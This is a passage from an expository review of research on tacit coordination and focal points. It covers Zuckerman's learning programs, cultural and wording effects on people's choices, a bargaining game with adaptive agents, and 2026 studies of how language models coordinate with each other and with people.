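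Predicting people in general also works less well when people differ. Mizrahi, Laufer and Zuckerman (2022), in *Modeling and predicting individual tacit coordination ability*, had 93 students play Mehta, Starmer and Sugden's game of assigning circles to squares. On ten fixed boards, the least successful player matched the others 2% of the time on average, and the most successful 66%. Players also varied in how much they relied on the rules. On average they followed the closeness rule in 69% of the games where it applied, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. A program trained on the whole group would learn to favour closeness, and would often fail to match a partner who rarely uses it.

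Zuckerman and colleagues acknowledged that even their simple games needed a large amount of data, from a sample broad enough to remove various biases, and that collecting answers from people is laborious. They concluded that FPL may not be practical everywhere, but thought it could be worth the effort where lives are at stake, as in search and rescue, or in caring for elderly people and in teams of humans and robots. Web searches and electronic transactions might supply data more easily for improving user interfaces. For a real-world trial, they proposed a military task that manned and unmanned aircraft or land vehicles carry out together. In all their games, both sides saw the same board or list, but in 2007 they had also planned to study cases where the program is unsure what its human partner can see.

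## How culture, wording and the kind of partner change the focal point, 2011 to 2026

People can see different focal points on the same board. Zuckerman and colleagues found this when they repeated one of Schelling's puzzles. Everyone has to tick the same square of a 4 by 4 grid, which has no centre square. Of Schelling's 41 respondents, 24 ticked the upper-left corner, and all but three ticked a square on the diagonal that starts there. Of the 81 first-year students in the repeat, who write from right to left, 40 ticked the upper-left corner and 32 the upper-right.

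They suggested that writing direction had turned the upper-right corner into a second focal point. That fits their firstness rule, but they had no comparison group of students who write from left to right. A program would still do better by always ticking the upper-left corner, which would match 49% of these students. Switching to the upper-right corner because of their writing direction would match only 40%.

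### Names, word order and training

The researchers also tested the effect of names in Candidate Selection, the voting game. They replaced the candidates' numbers with the surnames Brown, Cohen, Jones, Mitchell and White, always in that order, and kept the other traits random. Cohen is one of the most common surnames in Israel, where the experiment took place. Cohen received 27% of the vote, up from 16% for the second candidate in the numbered version. When the researchers added 0.15 to Cohen's singularity score, the correct classification rate of their Focal Point Learning program rose by 9%.

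Familiarity may not explain the change, because Cohen also stood out as the only Jewish name alongside four common American ones. A list of four Israeli names and one American name would separate the two explanations. Either way, 27% is not far above the 20% that random voting would give, so the name cannot have determined most students' votes.

Word order had a clearer effect. Schelling had found that 36 of 42 people chose heads when they had to match. Zuckerman and colleagues included the question in several questionnaires, in two forms. When the question was "Heads or Tails?", 23 of 30 people chose heads, compared with 13 of 29 when it was "Tails or Heads?". The samples are small, but a difference this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. Reversing the question removed the old focal point without creating a new one. Two people drawn from the first group would match 63%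 of the time, but two from the second would match only 49% of the time, about as often as two coin tosses. The researchers suspect that heads kept some of its appeal because it comes first in the usual English phrase, but they did not test this.

Shared training may also change the focal point. In a trial run of Pick the Pile, the game about choosing a meeting place, 14 computer science graduate students tended to choose piles in the same row or column, even when another pile was fewer steps away. The program measured closeness by counting steps, so it would have predicted these choices wrongly. Several students explained afterwards that they worked in robotics, where it is better to turn a robot as little as possible, and that they knew their partner was in the same class. The paper doesn't report how often they chose this way, and such later explanations are weak evidence.

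### Students in Israel and China

Zuckerman later worked at Ariel University in Israel with Dor Mizrahi and Ilan Laufer. *Collectivism-individualism* (Mizrahi, Laufer and Zuckerman, 2020) compared 93 Ariel students with 95 at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. The students played Mehta, Starmer and Sugden's game of assigning circles to squares on the same ten boards. The researchers compared each student's answers with those of others at the same university.

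The Israeli students matched 52.07% of the time on average, and the Chinese students 52.04%. The paper still calls the Chinese students better coordinators because they matched more often on seven of the ten boards, though one of those seven differences was not statistically significant. Overall, the Israeli students did enough better on the other three boards to make the averages nearly equal.

The Israeli students' biggest lead over the Chinese students was on a symmetrical board where none of the three known rules (closeness, equality and accession) gave an answer. The Israeli students matched 74% of the time and the Chinese students 49%, which is no better than chance. With two options, a 74% match rate means that about 85% of the Israeli students made the same choice, so they had a focal point that the rules don't explain. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that Israelis favour the right-hand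 side in symmetrical games, citing the 2011 paper, but in that paper's grid puzzle more students chose the upper-left corner than the upper-right.

The groups did play differently. About 47% of the Chinese students were in a cluster that mainly followed closeness, compared with 28% of the Israelis. Another 23% of the Israelis were in two clusters that used the rules less consistently and matched less often, which had no counterpart in the Chinese group. These differences could help a program that knows where its partner comes from. But the researchers didn't compare answers across the two universities, so the study doesn't show how well an Israeli and a Chinese student would coordinate.

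They also found that adding cultural background to a formula for predicting how well a person coordinates reduced its average error from 0.039 to 0.033, about 16% (they report 18.5% because they divide by the smaller error). The formula also requires how often the person uses each rule, which a program would not have for a stranger.

### When the players want different things

In *Using a Stochastic Agent Model to Optimize Performance* (2020), Mizrahi, Zuckerman and Laufer built a program for a game where the players' interests diverge. The Bargaining Table is a 9 by 9 board with a blue square for one player, an orange square for the other, and several discs worth different amounts. Each player privately assigns every disc to one of the squares. If both assign a disc to the same square, that square's owner gets the disc's full value; otherwise both players lose 20% of that value. For example,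 if they agree on a disc worth 5, one player gets 5 points and the other gets nothing, but if they disagree, each loses 1 point.

The focal solution gives each disc to the nearer square, but the resulting split can be very unequal. On one board, blue gets 7 points and orange gets 2. Slightly more than half of the players this rule favoured claimed less than it gave them, and 55% of those it disadvantaged claimed more.

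The small penalty also encourages greed. Suppose a disc is worth *v* and the other player will give it to you with probability *q*. Claiming it earns *qv* − 0.2*v*(1 − *q*) on average, and conceding it earns −0.2*qv*, because the penalty also applies if each player tries to give the disc to the other. Claiming is better whenever *q* is above 1/7.

How a person handles this conflict depends partly on their social value orientation, meaning how they weigh their own gain against another's. The researchers measured it with six tasks in which each player divided resources with someone else, and summarised the answers as an angle. They then trained a set of decision trees on 380 games by 38 students to predict whether a player would follow the focal solution. Besides the angle, the trees used five features of the board:

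- how much closer the discs were to one square than to the other
- the player's share of the points under the focal solution
- whether that share was more than, less than or exactly half
- the total value of the discs
- the number of discs

The predictions were right 85% of the time with the angle and 68% without it. Players followed the focal solution in only 131 of the 380 games, so always predicting that they wouldn't follow it would have been right 66% of the time. The board features alone added very little to that. Accuracy may also be lower than 85% for new players. Each student played ten games, and the researchers split the games at random, so the trees could have learned to recognise a student by their angle.

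The researchers' program, which they called the adaptive agent, followed the focal solution with the same probability it predicted for its partner, and otherwise claimed every disc. If it estimated a 70% chance that its partner would follow the focal solution, it did so itself with probability 0.7. The researchers tested it on ten fixed boards against the recorded choices of 93 new students. They compared it with a greedy program that always claimed every disc, a cooperative program that always followed the focal solution, and a program that chose between these two policies from the partner's angle alone. They reported that the adaptive agent earned a higher average payoff than the other programs and than people playing people.

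Aharon and colleagues later recalculated the payoffs from the original data. They also tested GPT-oss-120B, a downloadable language model from OpenAI, which was given only the rules and the board. The table shows each player's average points over the ten boards when playing the blue side against people.

| Blue player | Blue's points | Human partner's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
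| Greedy program | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |
| Adaptive agent | 36.1 | 16.0 | 52.1 |
| Cooperative program | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |

Aharon and colleagues consider their recalculation consistent with the original results, but in it the greedy program earned slightly more than the adaptive agent. The adaptive agent's advantage was that it earned nearly as much without leaving its partner with a loss. Mizrahi and colleagues acknowledge that it also had information about its partner's social value orientation, which the human players lacked. A program playing with a stranger would have to obtain that information before the game.

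### Language models that play each other

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about people's habits, so they could recognise focal points that a designer never wrote down. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, put 12 open questions to 301 people in the United States and to 16 models, for example asking them to name a city, a colour or a positive number. Some simply answered, some had to match a partner, and some had to give a different answer from their partner. The table shows the percentage of pairs that gave the same answer.

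| Pair | Just answering | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14 | 31 | 4 |
| Two copies of one model | 58 | 72 | 27 |
| Two different models | 37 | 53 | 9 |

Much of the models' success came from giving similar answers even when they weren't asked to match, but they also adapted to the task. The number 1 made up 5.8% of their answers when they were asked only to name a number, and 78.8% when they had to match. Telling the models that their partner was a person changed their written reasoning but had little effect on how often copies of a model agreed. The study compares people with people and models with models, so it doesn't show whether the models chose what a person would have chosen.

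A model can easily coordinate with a copy of itself in some games, even when the options have no meaningful names. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, showed 13 models payoff tables and told each one that the other player was the same model. They rotated the labels so that a habit of choosing the first option would not be mistaken for coordination. Gemini 3.5 Flash achieved the best possible joint result in five of seven types of two-player game. Smaller open-weight models gained less, and several came close to the worst possible result when the players had to choose different actions.

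Independently built models had more trouble in a game from *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026). One player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog, and the other, Bob, has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal without losing points by leaving a light on or off, or give up 5 points to remove a wall that hides the animal from Bob. If they have not agreed what the light means, guessing from the signal earns an average of 0 points, while removing the wall guarantees 5.

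In one game, Gemini 3 Pro took "on" to mean cat and GPT-5.2 took it to mean dog, and each treated its own choice as the normal convention. Playing Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. When told that Bob was a copy of itself, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time and turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so the light carried no information. Renaming the signals "red light" and "blue light", or translating the game into German, also changed several models' choices, much as word order had changed people's answers to the coin question. Newer models did not consistently do better, and GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

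### Language models, people and written rules

Aharon, Kraus and their colleagues compared language models with people. They used multiple-choice questions that Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham for a 2010 study. The score is the probability that two answers match, multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1. People who were trying to match scored 1.85 in Amsterdam and 2.18 in Nottingham.

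The models sometimes agreed on answers few people would choose. Asked to match on one of five prizes, people overwhelmingly chose money, while the models most often chose chocolate. Among the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people favoured 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. More reasoning did not help, and GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then picked the first option on the list.

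Such differences matter when the partner is human. Mixing GPT-oss-120B's answers with people's lowered the matching score by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham, compared with people alone. If the mixed sample was half human and half model, the Nottingham figure implies that a person and the model matched no more often than chance. Similarity between partners may help a little, because Li, Min and colleagues (2026) found in *TUX* that people's judgements were somewhat closer to those of model agents with similar personality profiles than to those of randomly chosen agents.

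Aharon and colleagues then tested whether written instructions would help. One prompt listed the four focal point rules from Kraus's search programs. In another, they told the model that it and its human partner were both from Amsterdam or Nottingham, and asked it to choose accordingly. These are the scores for models from the same family trying to match each other.

| Prompt | Llama, Amsterdam | Qwen, Amsterdam | Llama, Nottingham | Qwen, Nottingham |
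|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added advice | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Four focal point rules | 2.17 | 2.08 | 2.05 | 1.77 |
| Shared local culture | 2.59 | 2.80 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

The rules therefore did little to improve agreement among models, and in Nottingham they reduced it. But they helped GPT-oss-120B coordinate with people. In the mixed samples, they reduced the loss from 0.54 to 0.06 in Amsterdam and from 0.87 to 0.66 in Nottingham. The cultural prompt reduced it to 0.09 in Amsterdam and 0.49 in Nottingham. That prompt also changed the partner from another language model to a human, so the gain may not come from culture alone.

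A hand-written rule can still be the better choice when it suits the game. On the Bargaining Table, the cooperative program used only closeness, yet it earned more than GPT-oss-120B for both itself and its human partner. Written principles also helped when both partners were models. In the cat and dog game, Hayler and colleagues gave both players the same general advice on coordination, and the players consistently took the safe 5 points. In some games, the researchers' system automatically discovered principles that worked better than hand-written ones. Shared advice only works if both sides receive it, which a designer cannot arrange with a human stranger.

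In search and rescue, one of the uses Zuckerman and colleagues had proposed for their method, it is hard to know when such advice applies. Aharon and colleagues gave models maps of 65 real incidents and asked them to predict where rescuers had found a missing hiker. The best of four prompts about human movement and prominent terrain reduced the average error by only 11 metres overall. In the 36 cases where GPT-5.5 judged that the hiker had ended up near a prominent feature, the error fell from 2,580 to 2,410 metres. But GPT-5.5 judged this from maps that showed where the hiker was found, which rescuers would not have during a search.
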